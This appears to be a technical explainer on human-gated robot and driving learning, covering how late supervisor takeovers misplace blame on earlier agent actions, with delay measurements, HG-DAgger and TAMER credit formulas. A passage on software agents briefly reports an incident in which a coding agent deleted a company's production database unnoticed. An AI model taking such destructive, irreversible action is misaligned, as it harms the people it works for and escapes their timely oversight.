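# Delayed human takeovers and the assignment of blame to earlier agent actions

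## Why a takeover comes after the mistake

Human-gated learning is a way of training robots and self-driving cars under human supervision. The machine, or agent, acts on its own while a supervisor watches. When it does badly, the supervisor takes control, steers it out of trouble and hands control back. Engineers then retrain the agent on a log of the whole run and use the new version for the next run. "Human-gated" means that the supervisor, not the agent, decides when control changes hands. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driver using cruise control or an autopilot, who leaves the car alone while it does well enough and grabs the wheel when it starts to skid.

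A takeover, which some papers call an intervention, happens when a supervisor seizes control or presses a stop button. Collecting training data from takeovers takes little effort, because the supervisor has to act only when something goes wrong. But people react late, so the action that caused the trouble comes some time before the takeover, and the log marks only the takeover. *I3L* (2026), for example, describes a system that trains mobile robots to handle objects. Each frame in its log is labeled one if a person is intervening and zero if not, and the researchers count takeovers by counting the changes from zero to one. The frame where the robot went wrong is labeled zero, the same as the frames around it.

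The fault step is the time step at which the agent took the action that made the takeover necessary. The takeover step is the time step at which control passes to the supervisor, and the delay is the time, or the number of steps, between the two. A late takeover is a hard case of credit assignment, which is the problem of working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later signal, good or bad.

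### How an agent learns from the log

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The state describes the situation at one time step, such as position, speed or a camera image. The simplest way to get a policy is behavior cloning, in which engineers record an expert and use supervised learning to fit the policy to the recorded actions, for instance by minimizing the squared difference between the policy's actions and the expert's.

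Cloned policies tend to compound their errors, because one small error takes the agent into a state that the expert never visited, where it is more likely to err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put the worst case at $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a run of $T$ steps, for a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits. With an error rate of 1% and a run of 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, compared with one if errors did not compound. The remedy is to train the policy on expert data from the states that the agent itself reaches, and takeovers supply some of that data.

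Other methods learn from reward, a number that the agent receives at each step. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. Engineers can log a takeover as a negative reward, or penalty. Because the penalty arrives at the takeover step, the method needs a way to carry it back to earlier actions.

That is the job of a value function, also called a critic: a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state, or from an action in a state. A discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 usually written $\gamma$, shrinks a signal for each step it travels back. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a penalty keeps about 12% of its size after 20 steps; at 0.99 it keeps about 82%. Temporal-difference learning updates the value of one step from the estimated value of the next:

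$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the current estimate for the state at step $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets how far each update moves the estimate. The simplest version starts with every estimate at zero and works through the log in order. The first pass changes only the estimate for the step just before the penalty, and each later pass reaches one step further back.

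### The stages of the delay

A takeover comes after the agent's mistake because the mistake takes time to show and the supervisor takes time to respond. The supervisor has to notice the problem, may wait to see whether the agent recovers, and then has to decide to take over and act.

The delay before an error becomes visible is the easiest to overlook. A wrong turn of the wheel changes a car's heading at once but its position in the lane only gradually. Research on drivers mostly leaves this stage out. The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for road-safety engineers, divides a driver's response into detection, identification, decision and response, and timing typically starts when the object of interest enters the driver's view. This works for a pedestrian who steps into the road, but it starts too late for an agent's steering error,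 so anyone who uses a reaction time from this research to find a fault step will look too close to the takeover. In *Driver Reaction Time*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green lists the impossibility of knowing when to start timing among the reasons why exact reaction times are almost never available for real crashes.

How quickly a person notices a fault depends on how obvious it is. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put drivers in a simulator that steered itself round a bend. Partway through, with no alarm, the researchers added a constant bias to the steering, and the car began to drift toward the edge of the road. Drivers took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel, and they took longer when the bias was milder. A driver's delay therefore varies even on one stretch of road, and it is longest for small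 faults.

Some of the delay is deliberate waiting, which quicker reflexes would not remove. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and let each of them step in once per tunnel. Novices stepped in early, on plain cues such as a stall or a nearby wall. Participants with more experience stepped in later, closer to the points where the designers had arranged for the robot to fail. The researchers attribute this to people who know the robot giving it time to recover on its own. Only five of the 27 counted as experienced, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction suggests that better supervisors would not necessarily take over sooner.

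Other studies have found the same habit. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, collected takeovers from people supervising a simulated car. Some saw the agent slowly going wrong but waited in case it recovered, while others did not react in time. They also expect delays to grow during training, because supervisors come to trust an improving policy. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. A stall often results from an earlier mistake, such as a bad grip or a wrong approach.

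The supervisor's last steps are deciding and moving. Green separates the time to choose a response from the time to move the limb, and both from the time the machine takes to respond. While the supervisor's hand is moving, the agent still has control and the log still records its actions. But the supervisor has already decided to take over, and the agent's actions during this time don't affect that decision unless the supervisor calls off the takeover.

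Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, represent all of this with one unknown number, $k^*$. In their formulation, the supervisor takes over at step $t$ if the agent's state and action at step $t-k^*$ looked too dangerous. Their snapshots from a driving simulator show a car out of its lane in the first picture and the supervisor stepping in at the fourth. A single $k^*$ simplifies the mathematics, but the steering-bias experiment and the tunnel study suggest that it varies with the fault and the person.

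### A constructed example

In an invented example that later sections return to, a computer controls a car at 10 steps a second while a supervisor sits behind the wheel.

| Steps | Time (s) | What the car does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | Steers toward the kerb | Has nothing to notice |
| 1–7 | 0.1–0.7 | Holds the drifting course | Still has nothing to notice |
| 8–13 | 0.8–1.3 | Holds the drifting course, now visibly | Notices, waits, weighs it up |
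| 14–19 | 1.4–1.9 | Steers back correctly | Has decided; the hand is moving |
| 20 | 2.0 | Gives up control | Takes over |

The fault occurs at step 0 and the takeover at step 20, a delay of two seconds. Holding the drifting course in steps 1 to 13 is a lesser fault, because a correction at any of those steps would still have prevented the takeover. The car acts correctly in steps 14 to 19, but the supervisor decided at step 14 to take over and does not reconsider. A real supervisor might see the car returning to its course and call off the takeover.

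A fair division of blame gives most to step 0, some to steps 1 to 13, and none to steps 14 to 19. The raw log contains only zeros up to step 19 and a one at step 20.

### Two ways in which delay spoils the data

One harm is misplaced blame, where a penalty or bad label falls on an action that did not cause the takeover. A learner that blames whatever came just before step 20 will blame steering away from the kerb. This is worse than learning nothing from the takeover, because the learner learns the opposite of the correct lesson.

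A method can easily build in this mistake by assuming that there is no delay. Spencer and colleagues start from a model in which the supervisor takes over as soon as the agent leaves the region of good-enough behavior. Taken literally, that model would place the fault in the constructed case at step 19. Their algorithm allows for some delay by treating a window of steps just before the takeover as suspect. But a window of six steps would cover only steps 14 to 19, which are all correct actions. A window of 20 would include the fault step along with the same six correct actions.

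The other harm is that the supervisor's own actions show how to recover from the mistake but not how to avoid it. They begin at step 20, with the car already close to the kerb, so they demonstrate steering away from it. The log contains no demonstration of what to do at step 0, where holding the wheel straight would have been enough. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path and a supervisor who steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns not to hit trees, but may not learn to stay on the path. More takeovers follow until one comes early enough to show how to prevent the first error. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary motorists. Because they respond late, the stretch they drive after a takeover includes states a car should not be in.

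Late corrections still have some use, because an agent that will sometimes end up near the kerb needs to know how to leave it. Zhu and colleagues grant that late takeovers might in principle make a policy more robust, as added noise can. The corrections are also imperfect. In *Q-OIL*, the human's action scored higher than the robot's under a reference value function in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

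Fixing one of these harms does not fix the other. Even if an engineer traced the fault to step 0 with certainty, the agent could learn to avoid what it did there, but it would still have no recording of the right action at that step. A method that ignores blame and learns only from the supervisor's actions has the same gap, because those actions begin after the mistake.

### HG-DAgger, the plain baseline

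HG-DAgger is a method of that last kind. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues proposed it in *HG-DAgger* (2018) as a variant of DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues developed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) still opens its account of human takeovers with HG-DAgger.

In DAgger, the agent drives, wholly or in part, and the expert supplies the right action for every state the agent visits. Engineers add these state-action pairs to the data, retrain the agent, and repeat. In the constructed case, the expert would also label step 0 with "hold straight", so the data would show how to prevent the mistake. But people label badly when the car does not respond to them. A driver whose steering has no effect, or only an occasional one, gets no proper feedback and starts to overcorrect.

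HG-DAgger therefore gives the supervisor full control from the takeover until the handback, and keeps only what the supervisor does in between. The data from round $i$ are

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t) = 1\}$$

where $o_t$ is what the policy observes at step $t$, $\pi_H(x_t)$ is the human's action in the true state $x_t$, and $g(x_t)$ equals 1 while the human has control. After each round, engineers retrain the policy on everything gathered so far, including a first batch of ordinary expert driving.

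Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert actions, and then had five more rounds of training with about 2,000 actions each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further behavior cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and behavior cloning had one collision and six road departures. The researchers say the road data are too limited to support strong conclusions.

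In the constructed car example, this run adds new data only from step 20 onward, so the correct steering in steps 14 to 19 cannot be blamed. But the new data also omit the state at step 0, so the policy's choice there can improve only by generalizing from other data, such as the first batch of expert driving, which did not prevent the error the first time. Kelly and colleagues note in a footnote that HG-DAgger does not suit domains where the human cannot quickly spot and react to danger. Zhu and colleagues later found that HG-DAgger learned less from late takeovers than from prompt ones.

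One part of HG-DAgger, its safety threshold, does depend on when the human takes over. The policy is a group of neural networks, and the algorithm measures doubt by how much their outputs differ. It records the doubt at each takeover step and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, collisions were 12 times rarer when the car started in a state with doubt below the threshold. But when the takeover is late, the algorithm records the doubt at step 20, beside the kerb, instead of the doubt at step 0. If doubt rises as the car strays into unfamiliar states, the threshold will be too high. In Kelly and colleagues' risk maps, a threshold only slightly higher than the learned one marked dangerous parts of the road as safe.

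## Measuring how late takeovers come

An engineer tracing a takeover back to its fault step has to know how far back to look. Most of the available measurements come from research on automated driving, and most of that research times only part of the delay between the fault and the takeover. In a typical experiment, the takeover is prompted: the car sounds an alarm when the driver needs to take over, and the researchers time the driver's response from the alarm. A supervisor watching a learning agent usually gets no alarm and has to notice the fault first, so the takeover is unprompted.

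### Drivers taking over from a car

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, and the drivers used about a third of that time.

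Drivers in the other experiments also took over more slowly when they had more time. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. In experiments that compared a short and a long time limit, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that takeover times depend on how soon drivers want to act as well as on how soon they can. An engineer who measures delays in emergencies will therefore underestimate the delays for slow, mild faults.

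In experiments that included conditions both with and without a takeover request, the request shortened the takeover time by 0.58 seconds on average. Across all 520 conditions, the 34 without a request had a shorter average time than the rest (2.40 seconds compared with 2.75), but experiments without a request more often used systems that require the driver to keep watching the road, while experiments with one more often let drivers read or hold a phone. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer review of 51 studies, links alerts to takeover times 64.7% shorter. The two reviews agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size, so neither figure would work as a standard correction for converting prompted times into unprompted ones.

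The averages are also too low because they exclude drivers who never reacted and so had no takeover time. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where a slow response has no real consequences.

The closest match to an agent's silent mistake is the steering-bias experiment by Mole and colleagues. They graded each fault by the time $F$ that the car would need to leave its lane if nobody acted. Their fitted line implies an average reaction time, in seconds, of

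$$RT \approx 0.64F - 0.33$$

Drivers therefore take over about 1.6 seconds after a fault that would take the car out of its lane in three seconds, and about 3.5 seconds after one that would take six. When they also had to count target letters they heard, they responded about 0.1 seconds later. In 14% of the 15-second trials, the driver had not taken over by the end, so the experiment missed the slowest responses to the mildest faults.

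The same driver could respond to the same fault at quite different times. In Mole and colleagues' model, variation within individual drivers made up about 61% of the spread in predicted responses, and differences between drivers about 35%. Measuring each supervisor's average would therefore remove only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested how quickly drivers responded to steering errors on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona. Twenty drivers let a BMW steer itself while a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly triggered two drifts toward the shoulder, the first with an alarm and the second without. The researchers had usable video of 18 drivers and measured their reaction times from the start of the sideways movement. The times ranged from 0.42 to 1.44 seconds and were longer without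 the alarm. The drivers began to steer almost as soon as their hands reached the wheel.

These times are short partly because the safety driver triggered a drift only when the driver was attentive and no other vehicle was close. Before the silent drift, every driver had already experienced one with an alarm, and Zhang and colleagues found that people take over about a second faster the second time. So the true difference between prompted and unprompted takeovers is probably larger than the one Witt and colleagues measured.

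For professional safety drivers, who sit in test vehicles on public roads, the main source is a set of reports that California requires from companies testing automated cars. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) analyzes the reaction times that companies reported for 2015 to 2017. Companies had to include these times only in early versions of the California reports, where the average was about 0.83 seconds. This is how long a driver took to take control in a disengagement, when the automated mode switches off. It is a lower limit on the delay because it excludes any time the car had already been going wrong.

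### Supervisors of remote robots

Delays can be far longer with slow robots, because a robot stuck in a tunnel seldom requires anyone to act at once. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, the standard deviation of takeover times, calculated from the published analysis of variance, was more than a minute and a half, even among people with similar experience watching the same tunnel. The tunnel affected takeover time more than the supervisor's experience did, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.10. The analysis appears to treat the 108 takeovers as independent, although 27 people made four each, so the effect of experience is less certain than its p-value of 0.006 suggests.

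Jiang and colleagues timed each takeover relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at its planned failure point for 10 seconds, a threshold based on the scenario designer's judgment. A delay of zero therefore means that the supervisor took over 10 seconds after the visible failure, and longer after whatever choice of route led to it.

Waiting often made sense. One participant with intermediate experience reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. The researchers ran the simulation forward from each takeover. The robot explored more ground after help from experienced or intermediate supervisors than it did alone, but help from novices, who stepped in earliest, made no significant difference. Better placement of waypoints explains some of this difference between groups, so the result does not show that waiting alone was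 useful. Participants were also limited to one takeover per tunnel, which may have encouraged them to delay using it.

### The *Q-OIL* study of when people step in

*Q-OIL* has more direct evidence on what prompts a supervisor to act. The researchers recruited eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, for 24 runs in total. The participants watched the arm from two camera angles and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that moved the gripper. The arm's starting position and the goal stayed the same throughout each task. The logs contain about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 transitions (single steps with a state, an action and a result). The participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of these transitions.

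To judge the robot's behavior at each step, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with its value functions $Q^*(s,a)$ for an action in a state and $V^*(s)$ for a state. They could then compare two explanations of why people step in.

One explanation is that people take over in reaction to a bad action. If so, the robot's action should look worse than usual, compared with the reference policy's action, when people take over. The researchers divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the reference action and found nearly the same ratio at takeovers as at other moments.

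The other explanation is that people react to a lack of progress. The researchers measured progress over the last $k$ steps as $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and task. In the runs they plotted, the value of the robot's situation had leveled off or dropped before the person stepped in.

If the robot's action just before a takeover is typically no worse than its other actions, a method that penalizes that action mostly penalizes ordinary behavior.

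The researchers turned the finding about progress into a model of when people take over:

$$p_t = \alpha \ \text{ if } \Delta_t < \delta, \qquad p_t = \beta \ \text{ if } \Delta_t \ge \delta$$

Here $p_t$ is the chance of a takeover at step $t$, $\Delta_t$ is the progress over the last $k$ steps, and $\delta$ is the least progress the supervisor will accept. The researchers set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the rates in the human data. They searched horizons from 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the combination that best balanced precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the model predicted. The researchers used one setting for all tasks and people.

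On human data held out for testing, the results were:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Quality of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

The progress model is the best of the three, but it is still a weak predictor. The random model's precision implies that people intervened at about 84 of every 1,000 steps. The progress model would flag about 290 steps. About 51 of those flags would be correct and 239 would be false alarms, and the model would miss 33 real interventions. The action-based model would flag about 330 steps, and about 38 of those flags would be correct.

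The instructions may also have influenced the result. According to the study's description, participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the researchers gave them instructions in those words, the data partly reflect the instructions. The model also requires $V^*$, which the researchers could get only by first training a policy that does the task well. An engineer with logs from an unsolved task would lack $V^*$ and have to use a rougher measure of progress, such as distance to the goal.

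The researchers built the model to replace human supervisors in simulated tests of learning methods, and it worked better for that purpose. Four people supervised six methods on two tasks, and the methods' final success rates fell in the same order with the model as with the people. That order can match even when the model mistimes individual takeovers, so the result is little help to someone looking for a fault step.

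### Three models of the delay

Anyone who assigns blame for a takeover relies on a model of the delay, even if only implicitly. The measurements above are relevant to three kinds of model.

| Model | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | Every takeover comes the same number of steps after its fault | Faults differ in severity, or supervisors wait for a recovery |
| Random lag | Delays vary by chance, and one distribution covers every fault | The length of the delay depends on the fault |
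| Trigger | The supervisor acts when recent errors add up to too much, or when progress stalls | The supervisor is distracted or acts on a forecast, or the engineer cannot measure error or progress |

Bi and colleagues write the fixed lag as $k^*$. It requires only one number, but published averages are a poor source for it. In the constructed example, the fault is at step 0 and the takeover at step 20. Subtracting the California average of 0.83 seconds from the takeover time would place the fault at step 12, when the car had already been drifting for over a second. Subtracting the 2.72-second average from Zhang and colleagues would place it seven steps before step 0, when the car had not yet done anything wrong. A fixed lag is most defensible when all faults are of one kind and require an immediate response.

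A random lag spreads the blame over earlier steps in proportion to how likely each delay is, so the choice of distribution affects how much blame each step receives. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, fitted mean takeover times better than a normal curve. They also found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time in a condition and its standard deviation, so an engineer who expects longer delays should also expect more varied ones.

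Even the right distribution of delays locates a single fault only roughly. Suppose that delays follow a normal curve with a mean of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about what Mole and colleagues' results imply for a fault that would take the car out of its lane in 3.6 seconds. In the constructed example, steps 14 to 19, where the car steers correctly, would then get less than 1% of the blame between them. But step 0 would get only about 8%, and nearly half of the blame would fall on steps before the fault. Over many takeovers the errors may average out, provided that the harmless steps differ from one takeover to the next. They won't if the agent always does the same harmless thing before it makes the mistake.

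The more serious weakness is that a single curve fitted to all takeovers mixes short delays after severe faults with long delays after mild ones. As a result, it puts too much blame on steps before the fault when the fault is severe, and on steps just before the takeover when the fault is mild.

A trigger model makes the delay depend on what the agent did. Zhu and colleagues assume that the supervisor takes over at step $t$ when

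$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

where $c^*$ is the cost that the supervisor privately attaches to an action in a state, $w$ is how many steps back the supervisor considers, and $\alpha$ is the supervisor's tolerance. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the *Q-OIL* model.) A single severe error can exceed the tolerance at once, while small errors take time to add up. A distracted supervisor has a higher tolerance and so responds later.

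Zhu and colleagues assume this rule and do not test it against human timing. In their experiments with a simulated humanoid, a computed version of the rule decides when takeovers happen, so good results there cannot confirm it. Mole and colleagues provide better support. They found that drivers' reaction time increased by 0.64 seconds for each extra second before the car would leave its lane. A fixed reaction time would have produced no increase, and waiting until the car was a fixed time from the edge would have produced an increase of a full second. The researchers suggest that drivers may respond to accumulated error. The *Q-OIL* data also support the rule, since progress over several steps predicted interventions better than the current action did.

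The trigger model also leaves out the time the supervisor needs to move. In the constructed example, the car has been steering back toward its course since step 14. With a horizon of six steps, the progress model could therefore measure good progress at step 20 and give a low chance of a takeover just as one happens. Adding a short fixed lag for the hand movement would help. The trigger model also leaves out errors from before the start of the window, however much they contributed, and doesn't account for a supervisor who foresees trouble and steps in before errors have added up or progress has stalled.

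Even correctly identifying what triggers a takeover explains only when the supervisor acts, not which step began the trouble. To divide the blame among the steps, an engineer also needs to know how much harm each one did, which the log does not record.

### Estimating the delay in one's own logs

Published figures can suggest a range, but the delay depends so much on the task and the fault that engineers should measure it on their own system. A sensible start is to separate the takeovers that followed an alarm from the rest, because their delays differ. The log should also record who was supervising and, if the controls allow it, when the supervisor first touched them. Engineers can then estimate the delay with three methods, each of which has its own bias.

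**The engineer can plant faults at known times** by adding an error, such as a constant steering bias, to the agent's actions at a recorded step and measuring the time until the takeover. This is the only one of the three methods in which the fault step is certain. The faults should vary in severity, because one severity gives only one point on the curve of delay against severity. Mole and colleagues repeated four severities six times each and mixed in 24 other faults so that drivers could not learn what to expect. If the delays at one severity have a spread of 0.75 seconds, 30 planted faults are enough to estimate the average delay to within about a quarter of a second.

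Leaving out runs in which nobody takes over will make the average delay too short, so these runs should stay in the analysis, with the delay recorded as "at least this long". Some takeovers will come before the planted fault. Mole and colleagues dropped the trials in which this happened, which were 2.5% of the total. The frequency of such trials shows how often a supervisor steps in for other reasons.

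Tests with planted faults tend to underestimate delays. Supervisors who know about the test watch more closely, and practice speeds them up. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate the request responded about half a second faster. Safety rules can add to the bias by limiting the test to attentive drivers and empty roads, as they did in Phoenix. An artificial fault may also be more sudden than a policy's own mistakes, which can build up slowly.

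The supervisor can watch a recording of the run, stop at the takeover, and step backward to mark the first action that should have been different. The gap between that action and the takeover estimates the delay. This method works on existing logs and covers the agent's real mistakes.

Estimates of the delay can be biased in either direction. A reviewer who knows how the run ended may mistake a harmless action for an early warning and overestimate the delay. Marking the first visible sign of trouble underestimates it, because this misses the time before the trouble became visible. An engineer can measure this bias by mixing runs with planted faults into the replays, without saying which they are, and comparing the marks with the true fault steps. Having a second person mark some of the same runs shows how much the estimate depends on individual judgment.

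**Supervisors can give a coarse report after the takeover.** Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors to rate the lateness of each takeover on a four-level scale, because people are poor at giving exact numbers. This takes little enough effort to do for every takeover, and supervisors can also do it after all the data are collected. The policy did worse when the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with the level of lateness they had asked the supervisors to aim for, which shows that the ratings are informative.

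The levels mostly describe how close the agent came to failing, however, not how long ago it went wrong. A mild fault may be old and still look harmless. People may also misremember their takeovers. In *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered after taking over, and a third of those later thought they had braked. Half of all participants said they had not seen the visual warning. Confidence does not show which reports are reliable. Novices in the tunnel study were as confident as experienced supervisors, although their takeovers helped the robot less.

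The methods work best in combination. Planted faults show how the delay changes with severity, replays of a sample show whether the agent's real mistakes follow the same pattern, and coarse reports help sort the takeovers that nobody has time to replay. The result should be a range of delays for each kind of fault. If the range is wide, replacing it with a single number would prevent the training method from accounting for the uncertainty.

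### People interrupting software agents

There seem to be no comparable measurements of delay for software agents, which write code or use online accounts on a person's behalf. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, one of which is "no timely intervention". They note that incident records seldom describe the interaction between person and agent consistently, so the records are a poor basis for measuring delay. In one of their examples, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and the founder learned of it only afterward. In a case like that, reaction time hardly matters and the delay depends mainly on how much the agent does before a person next looks at its work, so driving data are no guide to it. Where an agent's log has a time for every action, researchers could measure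 the delay directly with planted errors and replays.

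## Spreading the signal over earlier steps by reaction time

The oldest remedy for late human signals models the delay as random and divides each signal among the earlier steps accordingly. It comes from TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone designed to let people who can't program train an agent (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009). A person watches the agent and presses one key to score its behavior as good and another to score it as bad. The agent learns to predict these scores and, in each state, takes the action with the highest predicted score.

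The original TAMER has no value function. The idea is that a person who disapproves of a move has already thought about where it leads. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, conjectured that this largely removes the credit assignment problem, leaving only a short delay to correct for.

An engineer can apply the method to takeovers by recording each one as a score of −1. But the conjecture fits takeovers less well, because a trainer who presses a key is usually judging something the agent has just done, while a supervisor may be responding to a mistake made much earlier.

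### The credit formula

Let $f$ be the probability density of the delay between an action and the person's score. If a step began $b$ seconds before the score and ended $e$ seconds before it, its credit is

$$c = \int_{e}^{b} f(x)\,dx$$

This is the probability that the person was reacting to that step. The formula assumes that each score is aimed at a single step, so the credits of all the steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone admit that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, but they expect little harm because the credit is spread out. They always set $f$ to zero for delays under 0.2 seconds, on the grounds that nobody responds that fast, and they drop steps so old that their credit is close to zero.

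*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews TAMER and its successors, but its version of the formula subtracts the times in the wrong order, which gives negative delays. The original papers are a better source for implementing the formula.

The simplest way to use the credits is to split the label among the steps. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactive Shaping of a Tetris Agent Using the TAMER Framework*, multiply the score by each step's credit, so a step with 13% of the credit for a score of −1 gets a label of −0.13. If the person presses the key several times, a step's label is the sum of its shares from each press, as Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

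The algorithm in Knox and Stone's main paper weights the prediction instead. The model predicts a score for every recent step, and the algorithm compares the weighted average of these predictions with the score $h$ that the person gave:

$$\text{error} = h - \sum_t c_t\,\hat{H}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\hat{H}(s_t,a_t)$ is the predicted score for the action at step $t$. The algorithm then corrects all the steps at once, each in proportion to its credit. Other data can still shift some of the blame. If the model has learned from earlier scores that some of the steps are good, its predictions for them stay high, and the remaining error lowers its predictions for the others.

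A third way is to weight the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, do this in a version of TAMER that uses a neural network and learns from screen images:

$$\ell = c_t\,\big[\hat{H}(s_t,a_t) - h\big]^2$$

The loss compares every step's prediction with the full score, and the credit only sets the weight of that comparison. If a state and action are so rare that they appear in the data with only one score, the loss is smallest when the prediction equals that score, however small the credit. The prediction for a step with 1% of the credit for a takeover would therefore drift toward −1 if training went on long enough and no other score counteracted it. Deep TAMER stores old scores and trains on them repeatedly, so an engineer who uses it on takeover logs cannot rely on small credits to protect steps that did not cause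 the takeover.

### The densities in use

Knox and Stone illustrate the formula with a gamma density, a curve with a long right tail, and give its parameters as 2.0 and 0.28. They don't label the parameters, but the sensible reading is a shape of 2.0 and a scale of 0.28 seconds, which gives a mean delay of 2.0 × 0.28 = 0.56 seconds. That is consistent with the response times they cite for people searching for items on a screen. If 0.28 were a rate, the mean would be 2.0 / 0.28, or about seven seconds. Software packages differ on whether the second parameter is a scale or a rate, so the two are easy to confuse.

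About 16% of this gamma density lies below 0.2 seconds, where Knox and Stone say the density should be zero, so an implementation has to cut the curve off there or shift it to the right.

Knox and Stone needed the formula for only one of their two tasks. Their Tetris agent acted less than once a second, slowly enough for people to score each move, so its success isn't evidence for spreading credit. In the other task, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone used a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Agents trained by 19 people did better in the first few attempts than agents that used ordinary reinforcement learning. But they report only one density for this task, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of density mattered.

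The gamma density is still in use. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, used it to divide a spoken "yes" or "no" among a simulated robot's last three steps. Their steps lasted 1.25 seconds, so a word spoken just as a step ended would give that step about 94% of the credit, and the density hardly matters with steps that long. Warnell and colleagues used a much wider density, uniform from 0.2 to 4 seconds (they give the lower limit as 0.28 in their results). Poole and Lee describe the choice of density as largely unexplored.

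### What these densities do to the car

In the constructed example, the fault is at step 0, steps 14 to 19 are correct and the takeover comes at step 20. For a gamma density with shape 2 and scale $\theta$, the probability of a delay shorter than $x$ is

$$F(x) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{x}{\theta}\right)e^{-x/\theta}$$

Steps 14 to 19 run from 1.4 to 2.0 seconds, so they cover delays from 0 to 0.6 seconds. With $\theta = 0.28$, $x/\theta$ is 2.143 and their share is

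$$F(0.6) = 1 - 3.143 \times 0.1173 \approx 0.631$$

Step 0 covers delays from 1.9 to 2.0 seconds, so its share is

$$F(2.0) - F(1.9) = 0.9936 - 0.9912 = 0.0024$$

About 63% of the blame falls on the six correct steps and about 0.2% on the fault. Cutting the density off below 0.2 seconds lowers the correct steps' share to 56%, and shifting the whole curve by 0.2 seconds lowers it to 42%. Step 0 gets less than 0.5% in either case.

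The same calculation for the other densities gives these shares:

| Density of the delay | Before step 0 | Step 0 (the fault) | Steps 1–13 (still drifting) | Steps 14–19 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 2.0, scale 0.28 s | 0.6% | 0.2% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| Uniform, 0.2 to 0.6 s | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | 52.6% | 2.6% | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Normal, mean 2.0 s, standard deviation 0.5 s | 50.0% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 0.3% |

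The Mountain Car density does worst, since it assigns all the blame to steering away from the kerb. The normal density, the previous section's example of a random lag, is the only one of the four that assigns little blame to the correct steps.

The gamma density has a mean of 0.56 seconds, close to the 0.6 seconds that the supervisor in the example takes to move a hand to the wheel, so it dates the supervisor's decision quite well. But the car had already been drifting for 1.4 seconds when the supervisor made that decision, and a motor reaction time doesn't cover that earlier period.

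### Fitting the whole delay instead

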